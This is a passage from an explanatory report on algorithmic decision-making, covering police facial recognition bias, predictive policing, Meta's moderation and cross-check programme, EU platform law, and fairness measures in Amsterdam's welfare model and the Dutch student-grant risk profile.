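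The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold police now use, but the Home Office said that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the groups' error rates differ widely. In the year to March 2026, police made 291,341 retrospective searches and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

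Ministers have known about the bias since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late November 2025, the week before the Home Office published the test. Its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Fear that people would game the system can't excuse the delay, because a suspect can't use the error rate for Black women to avoid being recognised.

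Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that police were also using an old version of the software, 5.5, when Cognitec had reached 5.9, and Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm instead. Its *Summary* (2025) of tests on that product reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office expected to introduce it in 2026 but now says forces can have it from 2027.

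### Human checks and wrongful arrests

Checking a face recognition match is hard because the software has picked out the faces that look most alike. This weakens the police argument that a wrong match does little harm because people check it. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on lists of possible matches from a system for screening passport applications. Students made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist face examiners scored 20 percentage points higher, so training can help.

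In November 2026, the police inspectorate found weaknesses in the British checks on face recognition. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, this led to inappropriate action. Forces had also kept custody pictures that they should have deleted.

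As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That is some evidence that the checks work, but campaigners say police don't always log their searches. If so, an arrested person may never learn that software suggested their name. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said in Preston, Lowe and colleagues' *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that they knew of no individual harmed by the bias, but they put this down to luck rather than design.

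The United States has no official count of wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition match. The Washington Post had identified at least eight by January 2025, but the known cases are too few, and come to light too haphazardly, to yield an error rate. In one of them, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 over stolen watches and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor image from a shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. Her choice added little evidence, because the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

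### The case for using it

Witnesses misidentify people even when police use no software. A 2020 review by Gary Wells and colleagues pooled records of 6,734 real police line-ups and found that witnesses picked a filler, someone the police knew to be innocent, in about 24% of them. Police don't arrest fillers, but the figure shows how often sincere witnesses choose the wrong face. A face search can reduce the number of innocent people police stop if it replaces a vague description that would fit many young men in a district.

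The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, some of them for rape and kidnap. Reported crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. It isn't clear how much of the fall the cameras caused without a comparison with similar places that had none. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions.

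Police can also point out that many victims of crime live in the neighbourhoods where police most want cameras. In American survey data for 2008 to 2012, people in poor households suffered violent crime at more than twice the rate of people in high-income ones. Removing cameras from poor areas would spare innocent residents some false alerts but could leave them with more violence. This supports placing cameras where crime is high, but not using a threshold that produces more wrong matches for some groups, because the people whom the software misidentifies may live there too.

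### Predicting where crime will happen

Police also use software to decide which streets to patrol. The Dutch police ran their Crime Anticipation System from 2015 to 2025. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system divided an area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted incidents of a particular crime in or near the square over the previous 12 weeks, and the known suspects for that crime who lived nearby. A statistical model used these counts to estimate the probability of another incident, and staff combined a map of these probabilities with other information to plan patrols.

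A predictive policing system can reinforce existing patrol patterns, just as a welfare-fraud model can reinforce uneven investigations when it learns from them. Suppose two squares have equal amounts of drug dealing, but police patrol square A three times as much as square B, and so record three deals in A and one in B. If the next 40 hours of patrols are divided in proportion to those records, A will get 30 hours and B will get 10.

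Crimes that residents report weaken this loop. If each square also has ten burglaries and residents report them all, the records contain 13 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A next gets about 22 hours and B about 18. But if people in B distrust the police and report only half of their burglaries, B gets fewer than 13 hours. Poor areas can end up with too little policing as well as too much. The Dutch police acknowledged in the register that an area with no reports may still need extra officers. Their count of known suspects had the opposite weakness, because police are likely to know more suspects in places they already watch.

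The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a commercial prediction algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have concentrated police in mostly Black and low-income neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, a team that included a founder of the company selling the algorithm found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when officers followed its predictions and days when they followed those of human analysts. The analysts may have had the same bias, so the result doesn't show that either method was fair. Statewatch's *New technology old injustice* argues that place-based systems do lead to racial and socio-economic profiling.

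The Dutch police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025, and NL Times reported its end on 27 February 2026. The only explanation in the register is that the decision followed a regular police evaluation. Residents of the squares that CAS marked as risky can't tell from this whether the system failed to prevent crime, treated some neighbourhoods unfairly or cost too much.

### Face scans by US immigration officers

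American immigration agents can photograph someone in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify, which searches government records for the face and returns a possible name and immigration details. The app came into use in May 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026. According to an internal privacy document published by the news site 404 Media, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

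An agent testified in an Oregon court case that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said immigration officials had told him that agents could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. If agents do this, a citizen whom the app misidentifies has to disprove the match without relying on the usual proof of citizenship.

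The agents need to reveal much less. Federal rules require immigration officers making an arrest to identify themselves as such as soon as it is practical and safe, but not to give their names, and many agents have worn masks. The department says this protects them and their families from threats and from people who publish their home addresses. In October 2025 a federal judge in Chicago ordered most uniformed agents there to wear visible identification but, to accommodate that concern, let them use a number instead of a name. The following month an appeals court suspended the broader order that replaced hers, finding it went too far. A hostile crowd would have learned almost nothing from a number, but a court or complaints office could have used it to find out who had made an arrest.

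## Content moderation: who must explain themselves to platforms

*Content moderation* means finding and acting on posts that break a platform's rules or the law. Social media users often don't notice when software judges one of their posts and the platform shows it to fewer people, whereas someone photographed in the street by an immigration agent at least knows about the scan. Losing a post usually does much less harm than losing a welfare benefit, although a trader who sells through Instagram can lose an income along with an account.

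### What happens to a flagged post

In an invented example, a woman posts the racist insult that a stranger shouted at her on a bus, to show people what happened. A *classifier*, a program trained on posts that people have labelled, gives her post a score of 0.91 for hate speech. The platform automatically deletes posts that score above 0.95. It sends those between 0.80 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and shows them to fewer people in the meantime. The reviewer sees the insult, doesn't realise that she is quoting it, and removes the post.

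| Step | What the user supplies | What the platform usually reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The post and the account's history | Nothing |
| Threshold | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reduced reach | Nothing | Often nothing, though EU law requires a notice |
| Removal | Nothing | The rule the post allegedly broke |
| Appeal | A request, and an explanation if the form accepts one | The result |
| Outside review | The case, any evidence and more time | The reviewing body's reasons |

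Since 2024, removal notices from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have named the rule that the user allegedly broke. Before that, users who wanted to contest a removal sometimes had to guess the rule. The change followed several cases brought to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions, according to the board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

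Knowing which rule they are accused of breaking is of limited use to users who can't respond. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that the appeal forms on Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, a user whose post quoted someone else could ask for another review but couldn't explain that it was a quotation.

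Many users have good reason to appeal. In January 2025, when Meta was removing millions of posts a day, it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

A removal can also lead to a strike, and repeated strikes can lead to a suspension. Meta now lets people remove a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson on the rule. According to the *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), more than 7.1 million Facebook users were eligible in one three-month period, and 80% of those who started the lesson finished it and had their restrictions lifted. This is an easy way to recover an account, but a user whom Meta has wrongly accused has to study a rule they never broke. The figures also don't show how many eligible users never started.

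### Extra review for prominent accounts

Under a programme called *cross-check*, which began in 2013, Meta keeps lists of accounts whose posts it won't remove until specialist staff have reviewed them. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists. The public learned how the programme worked in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. About 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were on the lists that October, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

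The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the fullest account of who was on the program's lists. They covered politicians and government bodies, news organisations, businesses, celebrities, people involved in major events and accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake. A dedicated team made sure all eligible government officials were enrolled. Businesses could qualify by spending or generating enough money on Meta's platforms. Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders, who depended on local staff to notice them.

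When a classifier or reviewer decided that a post from a listed account had broken a rule, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team agreed, the post went to a second team that could apply exceptions, such as newsworthiness. Difficult cases could then go to legal and public policy staff, and then to senior executives. A post could receive up to five reviews before Meta removed it, and the process ended if any one reviewer found the post acceptable.

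In 2021 Meta added a second route, which it opened to all users by early 2022. Software ranks flagged posts by features such as their likely reach and the chance that the first decision was wrong, and sends some for another review. This route gives ordinary users much weaker protection.

| | Post from a listed account | Other post chosen by the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
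| While it waits | Stays up until a decision | Stays up for two to four days |
| If nobody reviews it | Still stays up | Comes down |
| Flagged posts that reviewers found acceptable | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

Decisions on posts from listed accounts took more than five days on average. They took about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one decision took 222 days. Meta says most people see a post while it is new, so removing it after 12 days prevents little of the harm.

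The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The images stayed online for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It told the Oversight Board that it normally disabled accounts for this, but had only removed Neymar's posts. Meta later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook.

The lists also favoured rich countries. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through this review. Per user, the two countries had about two and a half times as many listed accounts as the rest of the world, and about seven times as many reviewed posts. Meta also earned far more from each user in these two countries.

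Cross-check would have helped the woman on the bus most by giving her a reviewer who could consider context. At the time, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Cross-check sent about 10,000 of them (0.01%) to staff who could apply the full set of rules and exceptions. A government minister's post would have been much more likely than hers to reach those staff.

Meta disclosed little about any of this, even to the Board. It fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions. It refused to say who was on the lists, citing privacy law, and took almost five months to provide limited data without names. The Board learned nothing about some Instagram accounts except that they existed.

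### The case for protecting large accounts

Defenders of such lists argue that a mistake matters more when it affects more people. If Meta wrongly removes a health ministry's flood warning, millions of people may miss it, far more than would miss a post with 50 readers. Prominent people are also targets for coordinated false reports. Reviewers can't examine every flagged post twice, so it makes sense to spend their time where an error would suppress the most speech.

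A large audience is a good reason to check posts carefully before removing them, but it also makes it worse to leave a harmful post up. Which mistake is more common depends on how often the first decision was wrong. Suppose 1,000 posts from listed accounts are flagged. If reviewers later found 90% of them acceptable, immediate removal would wrongly delete 900 posts, while a delay would leave 100 bad ones up for days. If they found only 30% acceptable, immediate removal would wrongly delete 300, while a delay would leave up 700 bad ones. Meta reported both rates within a single year, so the programme may have done more harm than good in some periods.

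Even these rates may make it look better than it is. A reviewer risks a complaint to the chief executive by ruling against a powerful politician, but not by letting the post stand. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether its final decisions were correct.

The argument also doesn't justify protecting accounts because they bring in advertising revenue. A shoe company's post may have as many readers as a reporter's, but those readers lose much less if Meta deletes it by mistake. The Board accepted that Meta could protect its business partners, provided it did so separately and they didn't compete with journalists for the same reviewers.

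### What Meta has changed since 2022

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to clear its backlog and, wherever possible, to separate business accounts from those listed on human rights grounds. It also agreed not to leave the most harmful posts up during a review, which it said it already did for some of them. The Board later reported that Meta had cleared the backlogs and cut a list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half. In its five-year review, the Board credited Meta with addressing the programme's bias.

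Meta rejected most of the proposals that would have revealed whom it protects. The Board wanted public labels on the accounts of governments, election candidates, media organisations and business partners, and would have let other protected users choose whether to be labelled. Meta replied that labels would attract attackers and encourage abuse of the system. It also refused to let people apply for protection, or to tell people who report a post that it came from a protected account.

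Keeping a name secret is reasonable for a dissident whom a hostile government might target. It does little for a cabinet minister, because Meta has said that if it lists one ministry in a country, it lists them all. Meta's worry that labels would lead to more harmful posts also implies that protected accounts can exploit the delay in removing them. Removing those posts faster would address this problem more directly than hiding the names.

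Users can now ask Meta to leave them off its cross-check lists, though it won't confirm whether they were ever listed. Turner reports that in March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Board how to cover more users, and that Meta later invested in a system that sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. Meta had also begun using large language models to give a second opinion before some removals. Extending such checks to everyone is the fairest answer to the complaint about special treatment, and cheap automated review makes this more practical than it was in 2022.

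### Errors by dialect and language

Automated review spreads the burden fairly only if it works about equally well for different people. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues tested classifiers trained on tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and abuse. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. One wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. The bias began with the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

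Those classifiers are now obsolete, but commercial successors have had related problems. In a 2025 audit, David Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries, based on four datasets, to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the services relied heavily on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many posts that reclaimed slurs or argued against hatred, and missed too much hatred in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. Members of a targeted group could therefore have their own posts removed while abuse against them stayed up.

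Rebecca Dorn and colleagues (2024) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. They tested five language models on sentences they built from 109 templates. The models did worst when the text suggested that the writer belonged to the group the slur insults, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model would score 1.

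These mistakes are hard to fix without asking users to reveal more. Whether a slur is friendly or hostile often depends on who wrote it, so a moderator can judge it better by knowing the writer's race or sexuality. A platform could ask users for this information or infer it from their past posts, but a gay teenager may have good reasons to keep their sexuality from a company. Reading the rest of the conversation is less intrusive and would often be enough.

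Users of less widely spoken languages can have more harmless posts removed and more abuse left up. In 2025 Manuel Tonneau and colleagues published tests of publicly available hate speech detectors on 240,000 tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The detectors performed much worse on this ordinary sample than on the usual academic datasets, and especially badly in non-European languages. In 2022 Meta told Oversight Board members that for some languages its reviewers were not native speakers and used translation and software that highlighted slurs.

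A lack of moderation tools can also shield people who post hostile speech. Consultants whom Meta hired to examine the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza found that it had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* notes that Meta eventually acknowledged an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians' freedom of expression.

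Newer language models may do better, because they can take in more context and handle more languages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is beginning to use more advanced AI for enforcement. Overall accuracy won't show whether this helps speakers of minority dialects, since it can rise even if accuracy for them falls slightly.

### Names, faces and ages

Platforms also ask users who they are. Facebook requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life. In 2014 it suspended drag performers in San Francisco who used their stage names. It also locked out Native Americans whose surnames looked invented to the people who reported or reviewed them, and they had to send identity documents to recover accounts that were in their real names. In 2015 Facebook began requiring people who reported a false name to give a reason, which moved some of the work to the accuser.

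Requiring real names can discourage abuse and make it easier to trace, but South Korea's experience suggests the benefit may be small. From 2007, a law required large websites there to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that the number of illegal posts had fallen. In 2011, hackers had stolen the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean services.

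British and Australian law now requires some sites and platforms to check users' ages. Since July 2025, sites that carry pornography and certain other harmful material in Britain have had to use "highly effective" checks to keep children away from it. These sites can compare a selfie with an identity document, estimate age from a face, or use a bank, credit card or mobile phone record. Since December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The platforms can't make a government identity document the only way to prove age.

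That condition matters to people without documents. In a 2021 survey for the British government, about 4% of people eligible to vote had no photo ID in which they were still recognisable. Unemployed people and people with severe disabilities were more likely to lack it. If a site demanded photo ID from 1,000 adults like these, it would shut out about 40. If it first estimated everyone's age from a selfie, wrongly rejected 5%, and asked only those 50 for ID, it would shut out about two. The 5% is invented, and the result assumes that people without ID are no more likely than others to fail the face check.

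Age checks based on face scans also make mistakes. In early results from an official Australian trial in 2025, reported by the broadcaster ABC, estimates were within 18 months of the person's true age in 85% of cases. An 18-month error is harmless for a 40-year-old but can lock out someone who has just turned 16. The US standards institute NIST found in 2024 that the algorithms it tested nearly always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's. The Australian trial reported no substantial difference in outcomes for Indigenous people, although developers had little data from them.

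By January 2026, platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under the Australian law, according to the country's online safety regulator. The total doesn't show how many belonged to people old enough to keep them. The share of adults who fail every check is hard to establish, because sites can't distinguish adults from children among the people whose age they can't confirm.

Users who do have identity documents risk having them stolen if they submit them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' IDs from an outside contractor. Many of these users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age, so people whom Discord had misjudged took this risk to correct its mistake.

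Paying customers haven't always had to prove as much to platforms. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone could buy a blue tick marking their account as "verified" without meaningful verification, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which people in the EU had seen billions of times. The Commission suggested that Meta verify its advertisers; Meta already checks the identity of some, such as those running political campaigns. Meta can still contest the findings.

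### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to do much more of the explaining. When a platform removes a post or reduces its reach, it must send the user a *statement of reasons* that gives the facts behind the decision, the rule or law involved, whether the platform used automation, and how to appeal. Software alone can't decide the appeal. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied the duty to hidden restrictions, ruling that X had not properly explained to a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, why it had made his account harder to find.

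Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body at little or no cost. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, rules in the user's favor by default if the platform doesn't hand over the disputed post. Unlike Robodebt, this rule places the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. However, the platform doesn't have to follow the ruling.

Platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues examined 353 million entries that eight large platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that many were inconsistent and that X's had the most problems. Outsiders usually can't see the posts behind the entries, so a researcher can count the posts a platform says it removed for hate speech but can't check whether they were hateful.

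The largest platforms must give qualified researchers access to public posts. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study risks to society. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and prove that they can keep the data safe. A national regulator then sets the technical and legal terms of access (Stieffatre, *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*). These conditions are stricter than anything Meta asks of a listed celebrity, but some vetting is necessary because internal data can include private information about millions of users.

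The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading users about verification with its blue tick, keeping an unreliable public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) notes that the faults in the archive kept outsiders from examining potential threats. The fine didn't concern how X treats particular opinions, but PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported that it risked renewing a dispute with Washington over free speech. The US government has since said that it will join X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

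In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X's main promises are to improve its advertising archive, process researchers' applications faster, give researchers public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations.

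A board of national regulators judged X's plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission approved it anyway a month later, after clarifying several points that X must consider. X has until January 2027 to make the changes, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation.

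## Testing whether errors fall harder on some groups

Auditors of welfare models, like researchers who study content moderation, often can't tell which decisions were wrong. To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others, they need to know whom it flagged, whose case warranted an investigation, and which group each person belongs to. Rotterdam wouldn't tell journalists which claimants had broken the rules. Amsterdam supplied all three, as totals for each group, for a model it was trying to make fair.

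### Amsterdam's welfare model

The model screened new applications for social assistance. Caseworkers had previously done this and passed doubtful applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023 and, to their surprise, got them immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust the totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

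The model calculated a score from 15 features and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The features did not include gender, ethnic background or any other legally protected characteristic, though the designers knew that some features might act as proxies. The city trained the model on past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not, and admitted that this label left room for personal judgement.

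Lighthouse Reports published four measures of how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. From these it is possible to work out what would happen to 10,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy, flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Investigation-worthy, not flagged | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Not investigation-worthy, flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
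| Not investigation-worthy, not flagged | 2,261 | 3,928 |

The measures themselves come from dividing these counts in different ways:

| Measure | Calculation for non-Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 5,304 of 10,000 | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 1,768 of 4,029 | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 1,768 of 5,304 | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 1,768 of 10,000 | 17.68% | 13.70% |

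Among people who had given no cause for an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged, which made the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants. But its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch, and by that measure it looked biased against Dutch applicants.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

The measures disagree because the two groups have different base rates. In these figures, 59.7% of non-Dutch applications were investigation-worthy, compared with 47.0% of Dutch ones. Two formulas connect the measures:

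**false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate**

**false discovery rate = false positive share ÷ share flagged**

Suppose the city adjusted the model until the false positive rate was 30% in both groups. A larger share of Dutch applicants had given no cause for an investigation, so their false positive share would be higher, at 0.530 × 30% = 15.9%, against 0.403 × 30% = 12.1% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city instead set the false positive share at 15% for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. Because the base rates differ, the city can't make both measures equal unless the model never wrongly flags anyone.

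The other two measures can be equal across groups along with the false positive share. If the model flagged 40% of each group, and flagged 15% of each group wrongly, the false discovery rate would be 37.5% for both. But the model would catch 42% of the cases worth investigating among non-Dutch applicants and 53% among Dutch applicants, and the false positive rates would still differ.

A more accurate model can narrow the gaps between groups on every measure of bias at once, although it is mathematically impossible to make all the measures equal across groups. If Amsterdam's model had made half as many false flags in each group and caught the same cases worth investigating, the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have shrunk on all four measures. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition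 always increases it by another.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of unwarranted investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs to investigate only the people the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also have to investigate some of the people the model doesn't flag.

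For an honest applicant, though, the false positive rate matters more, because it is that person's chance of being wrongly flagged. Equal false positive shares would still have left an honest non-Dutch applicant at greater risk than an honest Dutch one. The city could defend this only if it trusted the difference in base rates, and it had reason to doubt it. Caseworkers may have been quicker to label foreigners' applications as worth investigating, in which case some of the 3,536 apparently correct flags were mistakes. With 500 such mistakes, the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants would have been 22.7% instead of 17.7%.

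### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men and, if anything, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

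To correct the model, the city *reweighted* the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. In an invented example, the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. The city can count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups contribute 50. It then swaps the two weights for the remaining applicants, counting each Western applicant as 0.83 cases and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group is labelled investigation-worthy, so a feature that merely indicates nationality no longer helps the model predict the label.

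This worked on the test data, where the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost the same. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than everyone else, and that gap grew too. The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real investigations. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had wanted to investigate fewer people, but it investigated more and was barely more likely than before to find a case that warranted investigation. The city shelved the model in late November 2023.

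More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A threshold suited to the training data was therefore probably too low for ordinary applications. Raising it would have been a simple way to fix part of the failure, because it would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city couldn't say whether caseworkers would have done better that summer, because it had replaced them completely with the model. It could have made the comparison if it had kept some applications under the old process.

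Amsterdam's experience supports testing fraud models for bias, but it is poor evidence that careful design makes them fair. The city found the new bias and stopped within months, though it had wrongly investigated people during the pilot.

### The privacy cost of testing

Amsterdam could make these comparisons because it knew applicants' nationality. But it would have counted someone with only a Dutch passport whose parents came from Suriname as Dutch and Western, so the test could miss bias against that person's ethnic group. Finding that bias would require a record of applicants' ethnicity, which staff at the benefits office could also use to discriminate.

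The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not age or gender. The AI Act makes an exception where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that how the two laws interact is still uncertain. In the case they studied, the operator had no data on ethnicity and overlooked a large disparity for more than ten years.

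The operator was DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO gave more than 350,000 students a risk score to help choose whom to investigate:

**risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)**

The adjustment could add points for students who had been registered away from home for a long time. The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those on the lowest vocational courses. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. A 21-year-old living seven kilometres from their parents got 55 points for age and distance. Without an adjustment, that student scored 66 (high risk) on the lowest vocational course and 44 (medium risk) at university.

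The formula did not include ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background (those who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was) were more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents, both of which added points. Age partly offset this, because DUO gave younger students more points and students over 22 were more likely to have such a background. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the designers relied on experience and common sense, and DUO did not justify the profile with evidence or properly investigate repeated warnings of discrimination.

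After press reports in 2023, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands for totals on students who received the grant. The office records where people and their parents were born. It rounded each group to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups smaller than ten, so auditors could measure the disparity without learning any student's background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reported that the profile was twice as likely to label students with a non-European background high risk as students of Dutch descent.

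Holstege and colleagues then tested whether a computer could find the affected students without any data on their background. Their tool works as follows:

1. It starts with all students in one cluster, each marked as high risk or not.
2. It picks the cluster in which those marks vary most and splits it into two groups of students with similar characteristics.
3. It keeps the split if both groups are large enough and at least one has as high a share of high-risk students as the original cluster.
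4. It repeats this until no further split qualifies.
5. It checks the differences on a fifth of the data that it set aside at the start. Without this check, a program that searches for differences would report some that arose by chance.

For 2014, the researchers left out students for whom the profile gave no risk rating, usually because DUO didn't know how far away their parents lived. The tool sorted the other 214,599 into three clusters. The researchers then used the statistics office's totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

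| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The results show that an auditor can find a heavily flagged group without asking students about their origins. But DUO could have learned much the same from its own scoring table, which gives more points to vocational students and those who live near their parents. The tool would be more useful for a model whose rules nobody can read. The tool also can't show that a cluster contains many migrants' children. Someone has to suspect that, and the researchers needed official statistics to confirm it.

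Neither audit measured errors. DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the students in the researchers' data by hand, too few to estimate how often it wrongly suspected each group. The audits compared the share of each group that DUO labelled high risk, which could differ because the groups made false claims at different rates. Under European law, once a neutral-looking rule clearly disadvantages an ethnic group, the body using it must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Students therefore didn't have to disprove a difference in false claims, and DUO had no evidence to justify its profile. The government apologised in 2024, set aside €61 million for compensation, and announced that it would reverse every decision based on the profile.

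### What DWP could test

In July 2025 DWP published *UC Advances Model*, a fairness assessment of its model for Universal Credit advances. It compares how often the model refers each group's requests to staff and how often staff then refuse the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. The figures are ratios, so 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

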